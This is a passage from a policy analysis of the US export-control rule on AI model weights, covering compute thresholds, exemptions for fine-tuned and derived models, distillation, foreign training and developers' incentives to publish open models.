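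Such estimates could easily differ by a factor of two. Suppose they put *R* between 2 × 10^26 and 4 × 10^26, and a company has a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. The model might be exempt or might need a licence. BIS set no margin of error and did not say that doubtful cases should be decided in the exporter's favour. Unless official guidance settled the matter, the company would have had to request a classification or treat its model as controlled.

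## How were fine-tuned models treated?

Many companies that download an open-weight model train it further on their own data and keep the result private. The floating threshold alone would have restricted exports of some of these private models. Suppose the best open model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train with the best public methods, so the threshold is also 3 × 10^26. A hospital group downloads the model, fine-tunes it on its own records and sends the new weights to a clinic it runs in Brazil. The new weights are unpublished, and their training total is slightly more than 3 × 10^26 operations because the original training counts. The group would need an export licence for them, even though they barely differ from weights the clinic could download for free.

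The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exempted models derived from published ones through limited further training. It explained that people may need to fine-tune open models for beneficial uses, and that "a relatively small amount" of extra training would not subject a model to the export controls. Law firms gave their clients three different accounts of how much training that allowed.

### The limit on further training

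According to WilmerHale, a closed model made from a published one remained exempt if the further training used no more than 10^25 operations or 10 percent of the training operations, whichever was higher. ArentFox Schiff and Perkins Coie both put the limit at 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent, but ArentFox Schiff bases the percentage on the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model, while Perkins Coie bases it on "the total training 'operations'".

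WilmerHale's numbers are wrong. In Note 1 to entry 4E091, BIS set the limit at 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent, whichever is higher. Ten percent appears in the entry only in a separate provision on training data generated by another model, and WilmerHale may have confused the two provisions.

BIS also gave inconsistent figures for the limit. The preamble puts it at 2 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent, but the entry, which is the binding text, says 2.5 × 10^25. The lower figure is probably an error. BIS does not seem to have corrected it, since the Federal Register's online record of the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) listed no corrections as of July 2026.

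The rule is less clear about what the 25 percent is a share of. BIS wrote "25 percent of the training 'operations' defined in Note 2", but 4E091 has two notes numbered 2. Technical Note 2 defines "operations" as the arithmetic of pre-training and all later training. The other Note 2 contains the floating threshold and refers to *R*, the number of operations needed to match the best published model with public methods.

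Perkins Coie's version fits Technical Note 2, the only one of the two notes that defines the term, but that note does not specify whether to count the operations of the published model or those of the finished derivative. ArentFox Schiff's version is close to the floating-threshold note, except that it uses the operations that went into the best open model instead of *R*.

*R* is the more likely answer. When BIS described the entry in the preamble, it used "Note 2" for the floating threshold immediately after stating the limit on further training. The numbers also fit, because 2.5 × 10^25 is exactly a quarter of 10^26. If *T* is the floating threshold, the limit *L* is

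*L* = max(2.5 × 10^25, 0.25*R*) = *T*/4

On this reading, a company could always use up to a quarter of the current threshold to fine-tune a published model, and the allowance grew as open models did. BIS did not explain why it chose a quarter.

### When a derived model needed a licence

If a company trains a published model further and keeps the result private, it needs a licence only if two conditions are met. The total number of training operations, including those used for the published model, must reach the threshold, and the operations the company added must exceed the limit on further training.

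In the hospital's case, *P* and *T* are both 3 × 10^26, so *L* is 7.5 × 10^25. Any further training brings the total above the threshold, so the outcome depends only on the limit. The table shows four amounts of further training under each firm's version, taking Perkins Coie's and WilmerHale's percentages as shares of the finished model's total.

| Further training | Total | 25% of best open model (ArentFox Schiff) | 25% of total (Perkins Coie) | 10% of total (WilmerHale) |
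|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^25 | 3.2 × 10^26 | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| 5 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^26 | Exempt | Exempt | Licence needed |
| 9 × 10^25 | 3.9 × 10^26 | Licence needed | Exempt | Licence needed |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | 4.2 × 10^26 | Licence needed | Licence needed | Licence needed |

A company would have applied for a licence it didn't need if it had followed WilmerHale's guidance at 5 × 10^25 operations, and might have broken the law if it had followed Perkins Coie's at 9 × 10^25.

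With smaller open models, the 10^26 floor usually mattered more than the limit. Suppose the best open model took only 4 × 10^25 operations, so *T* is 10^26 and *L* is 2.5 × 10^25. A company that adds 3 × 10^25 operations to that model exceeds the limit, but the total is 7 × 10^25, so entry 4E091 does not cover the new model. The company would have to add at least 6 × 10^25 operations to need a licence, and the exemption would not apply because that amount is above the limit.

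If the published model took 9 × 10^25 operations instead, the exemption matters. Further training of 2 × 10^25 operations brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the threshold, but the model is exempt because the further training is within the limit. If the further training took 4 × 10^25, it would exceed the limit and the model would be controlled. If it took 2.4 × 10^25, the model would be exempt under the entry but controlled under the preamble's version, which would set the limit at a quarter of the published model's operations, or 2.25 × 10^25.

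The exemption helps a company only if the published model it starts from took more than three quarters of the threshold to train. With a smaller starting model, the company uses up its allowance for further training before the total computation reaches the threshold. So if no open model had passed 7.5 × 10^25 operations by January 2025, the exemption covered nothing at first. BIS was providing for larger open models that it did not yet know of.

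### Published derivatives, closed parents and quantized copies

No limit applied to a derivative that its developer published. A laboratory could have trained an open model for another 10^27 operations and put the result outside the EAR by posting it. Before publication, however, a laboratory that had exceeded the limit for unpublished derivatives would have needed a licence or an exception to send the new weights to a foreign company for testing.

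BIS gave no such allowance for models derived from closed ones. The original training counted towards the derivative's total, so a fine-tuned version of a controlled model was controlled too. Fine-tuning could also push a closed model over the threshold. With the threshold at 3 × 10^26, a company that added 2 × 10^25 operations to its own exempt model of 2.9 × 10^26 would have needed a licence for the new version, while a competitor that added the same number to the published model of 3 × 10^26 would not. BIS's concern about theft partly justifies the difference, since a thief could already download most of what is in the competitor's model.

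Quantizing a model means storing each weight less precisely, for example in 4 bits instead of 16, so that the model takes up about a quarter of the space and runs on cheaper hardware. The basic method only rounds numbers and involves no training, so *E* is zero. A quantized copy of a published model was therefore exempt, even if the person who made it kept it private.

Rounding a controlled model's weights does not reduce the number of operations that produced them, so a quantized copy should have stayed under 4E091. BIS did not mention quantization in the entry itself. An exporter might have argued that 4E091 covers only values "learned during training" and that a rounded value is no longer one of them, but this would have been a weak defence for sending a working copy of a controlled model abroad.

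### Models made abroad

BIS mentioned quantization in the part of the rule on foreign models, which it controlled through a foreign direct product rule. Such rules extend US export controls to goods made abroad with American technology or equipment, and BIS normally uses them for physical goods such as chips. Here it treated the data centre as a plant, the servers and advanced chips inside as the plant's major components, and the trained weights as its product. If the chips or servers were subject to the EAR and appeared in certain entries on the control list, weights that met the description in 4E091 were also subject to the EAR, wherever the owner wanted to send the weights.

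A foreign developer might have tried to avoid the control by training a closed model on covered chips, fine-tuning it briefly on chips the EAR did not reach, and claiming that the uncovered chips had produced the final weights. BIS ruled this out in a note to the new section 734.9(l), which extends the control to foreign models fine-tuned, quantized or otherwise altered after the initial training. BIS also confirmed in the preamble that using uncovered equipment for the later training would not change whether a foreign 4E091 model was subject to the EAR.

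The note is badly drafted. It says that a foreign-produced item specified in 4E091 "includes any foreign produced item that is further trained". Read literally, this would cover every fine-tuned foreign model, however small. BIS can't have meant that, because it would make the 10^26 threshold meaningless abroad. ArentFox Schiff sensibly reads the note to mean that further training does not change the status of a foreign model already covered by 4E091.

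The reverse case is less clear. Suppose a foreign developer trains a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations entirely on uncovered chips, then fine-tunes or quantizes it on covered ones. According to WilmerHale's summary, weights that are fine-tuned, quantized or otherwise modified with covered equipment become subject to the EAR, so this small final step would be enough to bring the model under US control. ArentFox Schiff's reading implies the opposite, since the model was not subject to the EAR before the fine-tuning. BIS discussed only models that were already controlled before they were modified, and the text can support either answer.

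The exemption for derivatives of published models also applied abroad. If a French company had added 5 × 10^25 operations of training to the published model trained with 3 × 10^26, the resulting model would have been outside 4E091. The foreign direct product rule would therefore not have applied to it, even if all the chips were covered.

### Fine-tuning in approved data centres

BIS used the 25 percent figure again in a provision on where companies could train models. The diffusion rule let data-centre companies that passed a security review receive large numbers of advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment, provided they followed the guidelines in supplement no. 10 to part 748. According to the law firm Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025), the guidelines barred them from training models covered by 4E091 outside the nineteen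 listed places, or training them as a cloud service for companies headquartered elsewhere, unless BIS authorised it.

As an exception, an approved company could fine-tune a controlled model in a place not on the list if this took no more than 25 percent of the operations used to train the original model. BIS was clearer about this limit than in Note 1 because it named the model whose operations set the limit. It included no fixed minimum such as 2.5 × 10^25 operations.

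Weights fine-tuned under the allowance remained controlled. Suppose an approved American company keeps in its Brazilian data centre a controlled model trained with 6 × 10^26 operations. It could use up to 1.5 × 10^26 operations there to adapt the model for Brazilian customers. The adapted version would still fall under 4E091, with the same limits on storage and transfer as the original.

In this example the allowance is larger than the 10^26 threshold. While that threshold applied, the company could not have trained a new model in Brazil with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, but it could have used the same amount of computation to improve a model that was already much stronger. BIS may have considered this safer because the original weights had to come from somewhere else, under its supervision. Still, if the ban was meant to keep the largest training runs in the listed places, it would have become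 less effective as the original models grew.

### Distillation and merging

A developer can also pass on a model's abilities without copying its weights. In distillation, the developer trains one model, the student, to imitate answers generated by another, often called the teacher. The student can have a different architecture and far fewer weights.

BIS partly covered this with its ten percent rule on unpublished generated data, which could add a closed teacher's training operations to the student's total. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations and a closed teacher was trained with 5 × 10^26. A developer trains a student with 5 × 10^25 operations on ordinary web text and another 10^25 on the teacher's answers. The answers account for about 17 percent of the student's training, so the teacher's operations count too. That brings the student's total above 5.6 × 10^26, and the student is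 controlled.

But if the developer uses only 4 × 10^24 operations on the answers, their share falls to about 7 percent. The total is then 5.4 × 10^25, and the student is not controlled. It may still have learned just as much that matters, since a small number of well-chosen answers can teach a specific skill. The rule also ignored generated data that someone had published, so a student trained entirely on a public collection of the teacher's answers would not have had any of the teacher's operations added to its total.

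The developer could obtain the answers without exporting any weights, through an API that BIS had deliberately left open to customers across the world. Even if the student model was controlled, BIS would have struggled to prove it, because the finished file contains no record of the training data. The technology news site SiliconANGLE reported in 2026 that distillation was "strongly suspected at industrial scales", but that there was no evidence that Moonshot AI had trained its open model Kimi K3 on Anthropic's closed model Mythos. If a developer published a distilled model, it was exempt whatever its training data, and it could even have raised the threshold for the company whose answers it had learned from.

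Developers can merge models with the same architecture by averaging their weights, which takes almost no computation and sometimes preserves skills from each. A merge of two published models would presumably have been exempt, as a derivative with no further training. It is less clear how to count the training behind a merge of private versions. Suppose the limit is 7.5 × 10^25 operations, and a company makes two private versions of a published model, one trained on chemistry and one on programming, with 6 × 10^25 further operations each. Both are exempt, but a merge of the two would have benefited from 1.2 × 10^26 operations of further training, which exceeds the limit.

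BIS did not mention merging two fine-tuned versions of a model. Adding up the operations from both versions would fit its general approach of counting all the training behind a set of weights, but a company could have argued that the merge itself involved no training. A company might also have evaded the limit by adding slightly less training than the limit, publishing the result, and starting again from the newly published model. This would have been less of a threat to the rule, since the company would have had to make each intermediate version available to everyone.

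### Small amounts of dangerous training

*The Open Weight Paradox*, an article on the forum LessWrong, states in a heading that BIS "tried to control AI weights—then exempted most of them". This fairly describes how BIS treated derived models, because fine-tuning usually takes a tiny fraction of the operations that BIS allowed.

Fine-tuning a model on a specialized subject can take a tiny fraction of the computation that BIS allowed. The formula 6*ND* estimates the operations needed to train a model with *N* active weights on *D* tokens. For a published model with a trillion weights, all active at every step, one pass through a billion tokens of technical writing on biology (roughly several thousand books) takes 6 × 10^21 operations. That is less than one four-thousandth of the 2.5 × 10^25 that BIS allowed at minimum. A company would need about four trillion tokens to use up the whole allowance.

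Because the limit counts training operations regardless of what the data contains, it could stop a company from building a new leading model on top of an open one, but not from giving an open model a dangerous speciality. BIS could answer that anyone can fine-tune the same published model, so requiring a licence for one company's version would protect little. That is right if the training data is also public. But if the company used unpublished laboratory results, its version could give a weapons developer help that no open model provides.

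The limit could also be too strict. A company that used 9 × 10^25 operations to teach dozens of minority languages to the published 3 × 10^26-operation model would probably have needed a licence, even if the new version was no better at chemistry or hacking. The small biology model would still have been subject to the EAR's separate restrictions on embargoed countries and weapons-related uses. But its owner could have sent it to a legitimate foreign laboratory without a licence under 4E091 and without meeting the security guidelines that BIS attached to its exception for controlled weights.

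## Where would the threshold stand today?

If the rule were in force in December 2026, the threshold would almost certainly still be 10^26 operations, the level BIS set in January 2025. Open models have improved greatly since then, but their developers seem to have used less computation than Meta did in 2024. No published model is known to have taken 10^26 operations to train, so the exclusion for closed models overtaken by open ones would probably not have exempted any closed model from the controls.

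### Operations used to train open models

When BIS issued the rule, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had taken more computation to train than any other known open-weight model. Epoch AI estimates from the model's number of weights and the size of its training dataset that training took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, less than 40% of the threshold.

Most of the leading open models since then use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides the weights into many groups and uses only a few for each token. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 has a trillion weights, but only 32 billion are active for each token, according to the company's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025). The formula 6*ND* counts only active weights, so pre-training on 15.5 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10^24 operations. That is less than a tenth of Llama's total, although Kimi K2 has more than twice as many weights.

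The table uses Epoch AI's estimates where they exist. Epoch AI considers its "confident" estimates accurate to within a factor of 3 and its "likely" estimates accurate to within a factor of 10. The figures for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro come from the formula and leave out training after pre-training. LabIndex's *DeepSeek V4* reports that V4-Pro has 49 billion active weights and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, and Kili Technology's *Data Story* (2026) gives the same token count.

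| Open-weight model | Weights published | Training operations | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Low; size and data known |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | July 2025 | 3.0 × 10^24 | Pre-training only |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | Factor of 10 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | Factor of 3 |
| Grok 2 (xAI) | August 2025 | 3.0 × 10^25 | Low, by Epoch AI's label |
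| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | Factor of 10 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | Factor of 10 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | By May 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | Pre-training only |

Even if the true figures for the Qwen, OpenAI, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 models were at the top of their ranges, all four would be below 6 × 10^25.

The most likely exception is Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot AI posted on 27 July 2026, as Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. It has 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are active, according to the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. With that many active weights, Moonshot AI would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations in pre-training, ten times as many as it used for Kimi K2 and almost five times as many as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. With 33 trillion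 tokens, like V4-Pro, Kimi K3 would have taken about 2 × 10^25 operations. It would have needed 61 trillion tokens to exceed Llama's training compute.

*R*, the number of operations needed to match the best open model with public methods, could be higher than the number Moonshot AI used for Kimi K3 if the company kept important techniques private or trained the model heavily on closed models' answers. But if Kimi K3 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, *R* would have to be at least five times that number to move the threshold.

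The exemption for privately fine-tuned versions of published models helps only if the published model took more than 7.5 × 10^25 operations to train, which is three quarters of the threshold. Llama 3.1 405B took about half that many, and later open models probably also took fewer than 7.5 × 10^25. A company could have fine-tuned any of them without a licence by keeping the total under 10^26 operations.

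### Would Grok 3 have moved the line?

Elon Musk's company xAI has promised to publish Grok 3, whose training computation is well over 10^26 operations. According to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*, Musk said its pre-training used ten times the computation of Grok 2, which would put Grok 3 at about 3 × 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates 4.6 × 10^26.

When xAI posted the weights of Grok 2 in August 2025, Musk announced that those of Grok 3 would follow in about six months. He confirmed the plan in February 2026, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open-source Grok 3 model* (2026). The weights were still unavailable in July, according to 0dev's *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, a summary of a forum discussion, and xAI does not appear to have posted them since.

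It is doubtful whether a release on the same terms as Grok 2 would count as publication. Grok 2's licence (xAI, 2025) lets people copy and distribute the weights for research and non-commercial purposes, and for commercial ones if they follow xAI's acceptable use policy. Like Meta, xAI requires anyone who passes on the weights to include the licence. But xAI can also revoke its permission, and a user who breaks the terms must delete every copy. These terms restrict redistribution more directly than Meta's do. BIS might have accepted them anyway, since anyone can download the file. If it had not, Grok 3 would have counted as a closed model above the threshold, and xAI would have needed an export licence to post it.

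DeepSeek's terms raise no such doubt. It released V4 under the MIT licence, according to SemiAnalysis, and that licence lets people do almost anything with a copy as long as they keep the copyright notice.

Even if BIS accepted xAI's terms, publishing Grok 3 now would not raise the threshold, because better open models are already available. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, a score of 151.6 on its Epoch Capabilities Index, higher than the 147.4 it gives Grok 3's successor, Grok 4.

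An earlier release might have had a lasting effect on the threshold. Suppose xAI had released Grok 3's weights when it unveiled the model in February 2025, and the agencies had judged it the best open model and put *R* at, say, 3 × 10^26. The threshold would have tripled and stayed there, because BIS had guaranteed that better methods would not lower *R*. But DeepSeek was already publicly describing far more efficient methods, so the agencies might have found that *R* was below 10^26 even then.

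### Which closed models would need a licence

With the threshold still at 10^26 operations, the weights of Grok 3 and Grok 4 would need a licence. Epoch AI puts Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26, the largest known training run as of mid-2026. The weights of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, would probably need a licence too. Epoch AI's central estimate for that model is 1.5 × 10^26, with a plausible range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

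OpenAI's models from the same year may have stayed below the threshold. Epoch AI estimates 6.4 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4.5 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, though it labels the GPT-5 figure "speculative", meaning it could be off by a factor of 30. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, growth paused because the companies had run out of chips and researchers had found more efficient ways to turn computation into performance. Epoch AI's researchers expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with GPT-6.

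Developers rarely disclose how much computation they use to train their flagship models, so estimates for those of late 2026 are scarce. Most of these models have probably passed 10^26 operations. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Extrapolating from trends in investment and model releases, it expects around 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027. That projection covers notable models that come from a new training run, so it doesn't count fine-tuned versions separately. BIS would also have controlled those versions and some small models trained largely on a big model's private output by their developers.

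Nearly all of these models would be American. Alibaba keeps the weights of its largest Qwen models private, but Epoch AI estimates that Qwen3-Max took only 1.5 × 10^25 operations to train.

### The same score with fewer operations

BIS wanted to stop controlling closed models once people could download something better. For that to happen, the best open model had to be good and also take a lot of training compute to match. This table, based on Epoch AI's data, pairs each open model with an earlier closed model that has a similar score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

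| Open model | ECI | Operations | Closed model | ECI | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 | 142.2 | 4.0 × 10^24 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 142.0 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| Qwen3-235B, July 2025 | 145.8 | 4.8 × 10^24 | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 143.4 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.8 × 10^24 | Grok 4, July 2025 | 147.4 | 5.0 × 10^26 |

The open models used roughly 8, 31 and 86 times fewer operations. The uncertainty ranges of the scores overlap within each pair, so the scores are best treated as ties. The operation counts are even less certain. Epoch AI based its figure for Grok 4 largely on xAI's public statements, which it calls "often vague". If that figure were 30 times too high and the one for Kimi K2.5 ten times too low, Grok 4 would have used less computation than Kimi K2.5. But errors are unlikely to explain the gap in all three pairs.

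Progress over time also doesn't explain the whole gap, since the models in each pair appeared at most seven months apart and measured improvements in training methods are too slow to produce it in that time. Longterm Wiki cites an Epoch AI estimate that algorithms double in efficiency every 6 to 12 months, so the same result takes a quarter to half as much computation after a year. According to SemiAnalysis, Moonshot AI reports that Kimi K3 scales about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2, released a year earlier. The rest of the gap may come from differences between companies, training on other models' answers, or training aimed at the benchmarks.

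Even the slower rate undermines a fixed threshold, because over two years it cuts the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 4 to 16. Performance that took 10^26 operations in January 2025 would take between 6 × 10^24 and 2.5 × 10^25 at the start of 2027, and DeepSeek V4-Pro's training computation is within that range. If BIS was right about what models trained with 10^26 operations would be able to do, open developers who have never come near the threshold can now build models with those abilities.

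Open models can already do some of what worried BIS. Epoch AI reports in *Open-weight models* that its researchers used GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to attack the Firefox browser in October 2026. The model turned security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

The closed models in the table show the opposite fault. Grok 4 would still need a licence, although anyone can download Kimi K2.5 or the stronger Kimi K2.6. GPT-5 scores 150.0, higher than Grok 4, but could be exported without one if Epoch AI's estimate of its operations is right.

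### Reinforcement learning and run time

Training operations were a better guide to a model's ability when developers used nearly all of them to teach it to predict text. Developers now follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems and an algorithm reinforces whatever led to correct answers. According to 1011-a's *DeepSeek V4*, DeepSeek spent the equivalent of more than 10 percent of V3.2's pre-training cost on training it further, much of it through reinforcement learning. BIS counted this later training under the rule, but it makes outside estimates harder because the formula 6*ND* covers only pre-training.

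BIS did not count the computation a model uses at run time. Many recent models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and they usually do better on hard problems when they write more. Epoch AI lists tests of Claude Opus 4.6 with no such reasoning and with limits of up to 120,000 tokens. The number of training operations was the same in every test. A developer could therefore train a model to just under 10^26 operations and make up some of the difference by letting it reason longer.

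The price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has also fallen, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the level, according to Epoch AI. These prices reflect cheaper chips and competition as well as better models, and they do not measure the cost of training. But the decline means that someone with a downloaded model can afford much more reasoning each year.

The count also leaves out the computation a developer uses for research. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* compares what OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai spent on computation for research and development with the estimated cost of training the models they released, allowing for a delay of about three months between spending and release. Much of the money not spent on those training runs pays for experiments, and a company that runs more experiments may find ways to train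 a better model with the same number of operations.

Reasoning models would have caused the agencies particular trouble in calculating *R*. When a developer doesn't disclose its model's size and data, Epoch AI estimates the operations from benchmark scores, using models with known totals as a guide. To check the method, it left out each known model in turn and predicted its total from the others. The predictions were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the one for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. Epoch AI did not use the method for reasoning models, because their scores may depend on computation differently. To find *R*, the agencies would have had to make this conversion for the best open model, and nearly all the best ones are now reasoning models.

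### How far open models trail

By BIS's argument, a closed model stops being worth stealing once an open one catches up with it, so how long a licence requirement stays useful depends on how long that takes. In October 2025 Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged behind the best closed ones by about three months on average. For the first months of 2026 it estimated a gap of four months, or 8 points on its index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

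A second measurement, using a different index, gave a similar result. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) takes an open model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and finds the date when a closed model first scored at least as high. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, was 3.4 months behind by this measure. It matched GPT-5.4 with a score of 51, but the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

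The lag is longer in cybersecurity, one of the dangers BIS cited. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 on short hacking tasks and on longer simulated attacks. It did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before GLM-5.2, on the short tasks and about as well as Opus 4.5, released seven months before, on the longer ones. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for earlier open models. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on its own cybersecurity index. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in this field than the strongest closed American models. CAISI succeeded the AI Safety Institute, whose opinions companies could have used to classify their models.

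Public benchmarks may make open models look better than they are, because developers can train for tests they have seen. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The post also mentions that private tests may make open models look worse than they are, because the people who run them may use outside hosting companies, some of which serve open models in a degraded form.

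If the true lag is twice Epoch AI's estimate of four months, an open model matches a typical closed one after about eight months. The licence requirement would not have ended at that point. Open developers matched Grok 4 with less computation, so it would have stayed under control until one of them released a model trained with more than 5 × 10^26 operations.

### The case for counting operations

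Before a training run starts, a developer knows roughly how many operations it will take, because the developer has to reserve the chips. It can plan its security, apply for a licence and decide where to store the weights while the model is still in training. Benchmark scores are available only when the model is finished, and by then the company may already want copies in several countries.

The count of training operations is also hard to fake. A company that wanted a low benchmark score could train its model to fail certain questions, or test it with little time to reason. But it could lower its operation count only by training the model less, which usually makes the model worse. It could lie about the number, but investigators could check it against chip purchases, electricity use and cloud companies' records.

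Training operations still correlate with capability among models trained in similar ways at about the same time. Epoch AI was able to estimate operations from benchmark scores to within a factor of about two, which would not have been possible if the correlation had disappeared. The best closed models, most of which have probably passed 10^26 operations, are still ahead of open models that probably have not. A company about to train a new flagship model would have known in advance which side of the threshold it would fall on, and in most cases that would have been the side BIS intended.

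These advantages belong mainly to the fixed threshold of 10^26 operations. The floating part depended on the next open release, which nobody could predict. BIS could have served its purpose more directly by controlling closed models above a fixed number of operations and ending control of each one once an open model beat it on agreed tests. Control of Grok 4 could then have ended in early 2026. Developers would have had a reason to make their models look weak on those tests, but the agencies could have reduced that risk by running the tests themselves.

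## Did the rule reward open release?

The rule rewarded open release on paper, but it offered the least to the companies most able to train a model above the threshold. American and allied developers could sell access to a closed model almost anywhere without a licence, so they had little to gain from publishing it. Developers in other countries would have gained more, but few of them could have trained a model that large. Nobody can observe how the rule would have affected developers' decisions because, as Morrison Foerster reported, BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply it.

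### What a developer could gain from a release

The most direct gain from open release was avoiding the licence requirement. An American company with a closed model above the threshold would have needed a licence to send the weights to a single customer in Brazil, but it could have published them for anyone to download without one.

Publishing would have freed developers outside the nineteen listed places from more restrictions. BIS (2025) required a licence for transfers within a country as well as for exports. A Brazilian company that had trained a controlled model on US chips would have needed a US licence to sell a copy to a bank in São Paulo. Selling it to a German bank would have been easier, because the licence exception covered recipients from the listed places whoever the seller was. Publishing the weights would have let the company supply both banks without a licence.

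Publishing a model would also have let a company sell private versions of it abroad without a licence, because the rule exempted models derived from published ones. If the company's own release put the threshold at 3 × 10^26 operations, it could have added up to 7.5 × 10^25 operations of training for a foreign customer and sold the result under the exemption.

A developer could also have freed its older closed models from the controls by publishing a larger one. This incentive was weak, since most customers for an older model could then have downloaded a better one for free. It would have mattered mainly if the older model had specialized capabilities or customers had already built software around it. Even then, the company could have freed the older model by publishing it instead and keeping the better one private.

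A rival could have raised the threshold for everyone by publishing a large model, but it would have borne the whole cost while its competitors shared the benefit. A company with closed models would therefore have preferred someone else to publish. A rival that published a large model to undercut a closed one would also have helped the closed model's developer slightly, by freeing that model from export licensing.

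Foreign governments had a further reason to want the threshold raised, because it also limited training abroad, as Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) noted in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*. If a Chinese laboratory had published a model that raised the threshold to 3 × 10^26, an approved data centre in Malaysia could have trained closed models of almost that size. American companies could also have stored closed models below the new threshold without following the security guidelines for 4E091 weights, and some of those models might still have been worth stealing. But a government that paid for such a release would probably have valued these effects less than the influence of having its model used worldwide.

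### When would publishing have paid?

Suppose a company has already trained a closed model above the threshold. It can still earn a yearly profit of *H* under the rule without publishing, mostly by selling access through an API. It loses a profit of *F* because BIS will not let it send copies to certain customers, and it spends *K* a year applying for licences and meeting their conditions. If it publishes, customers can run the model themselves or buy access from a competitor, so it keeps only a share *r* of the total profit.

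The company earns *r*(*H* + *F*) if it publishes and *H* − *K* if it doesn't. Publishing pays if

*rF* + *K* > (1 − *r*)*H*

The left side is the gain from foreign sales regained and licence costs avoided. The right side is the revenue lost by giving up exclusive access. The table applies the formula to four imaginary companies, with profits in millions of dollars a year and *r* set at 30 percent.

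| Developer | *H* | *F* | *K* | Gain from publishing | Loss from publishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American, sells worldwide | 970 | 30 | 10 | 19 | 679 |
| French, trained on US chips | 180 | 20 | 5 | 11 | 126 |
| Brazilian, sells copies to local companies | 25 | 75 | 5 | 27.5 | 17.5 |
| Brazilian, sells mostly through an API | 80 | 20 | 5 | 11 | 56 |

Only the Brazilian company that sells copies gains by publishing. If licence costs are small, publishing pays when *r* is larger than the share of profit that the company could lawfully earn without publishing. The American company could still earn 97 percent of its profit, so the rule would give it a reason to publish only if it expected to keep nearly all its revenue afterwards. The first Brazilian company could earn only 25 percent of its profit without publishing.

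The numbers are arbitrary, but the difference between the companies comes from the text of the rule. Under the licence exception, US and allied companies could copy their models to secured data centres in most countries and share them with one another. They lost only the customers from unlisted places who insisted on holding the weights themselves. The second Brazilian company would stay closed because API access remained open to everyone.

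Andy Thurai, an analyst at Constellation Research, told TechTarget that the exclusion of open models was "strange" because it left the restriction applying only to commercially profitable companies. Those companies also had the most to lose by publishing. According to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership*, providers have a strong incentive to invest in closed models because they keep full control over how people use the models.

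The comparison leaves out the cost of training, since the company has already paid it. In ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND put the computing cost of a model above 10^26 operations at more than $100 million and the hardware at probably a billion. The law firm Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired, but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs* puts the computing cost at about $70 million. The Brazilian company that publishes would earn $30 million a year, so it would need more than two years to recover even $70 million, and few models stay competitive that long. A company that foresaw this would probably not have trained the model. For developers outside the listed places, the rule could have discouraged large models more than it encouraged open ones, unless a government or a wealthy backer was willing to pay.

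### Open source as an escape hatch

In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Harithas (2025) argued that the rule might push countries outside the listed places towards open-source AI. If developers there trained an advanced model on US chips, they could free its weights from American control only by publishing them. Harithas called this an "escape hatch". He thought China would benefit most because it was the most prolific contributor to open-source AI, although the US had designed the rule to preserve its own lead.

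Harithas then raised an objection to his own argument. Most of these countries would lack the chips to train a model above 10^26 operations and would have to rent them. The company renting out the chips would want to know beforehand that the developer would publish the model, but the developer would have no way to prove it, so a cautious company would refuse. Developers in these countries might then be unable to train any model above the threshold, open or closed.

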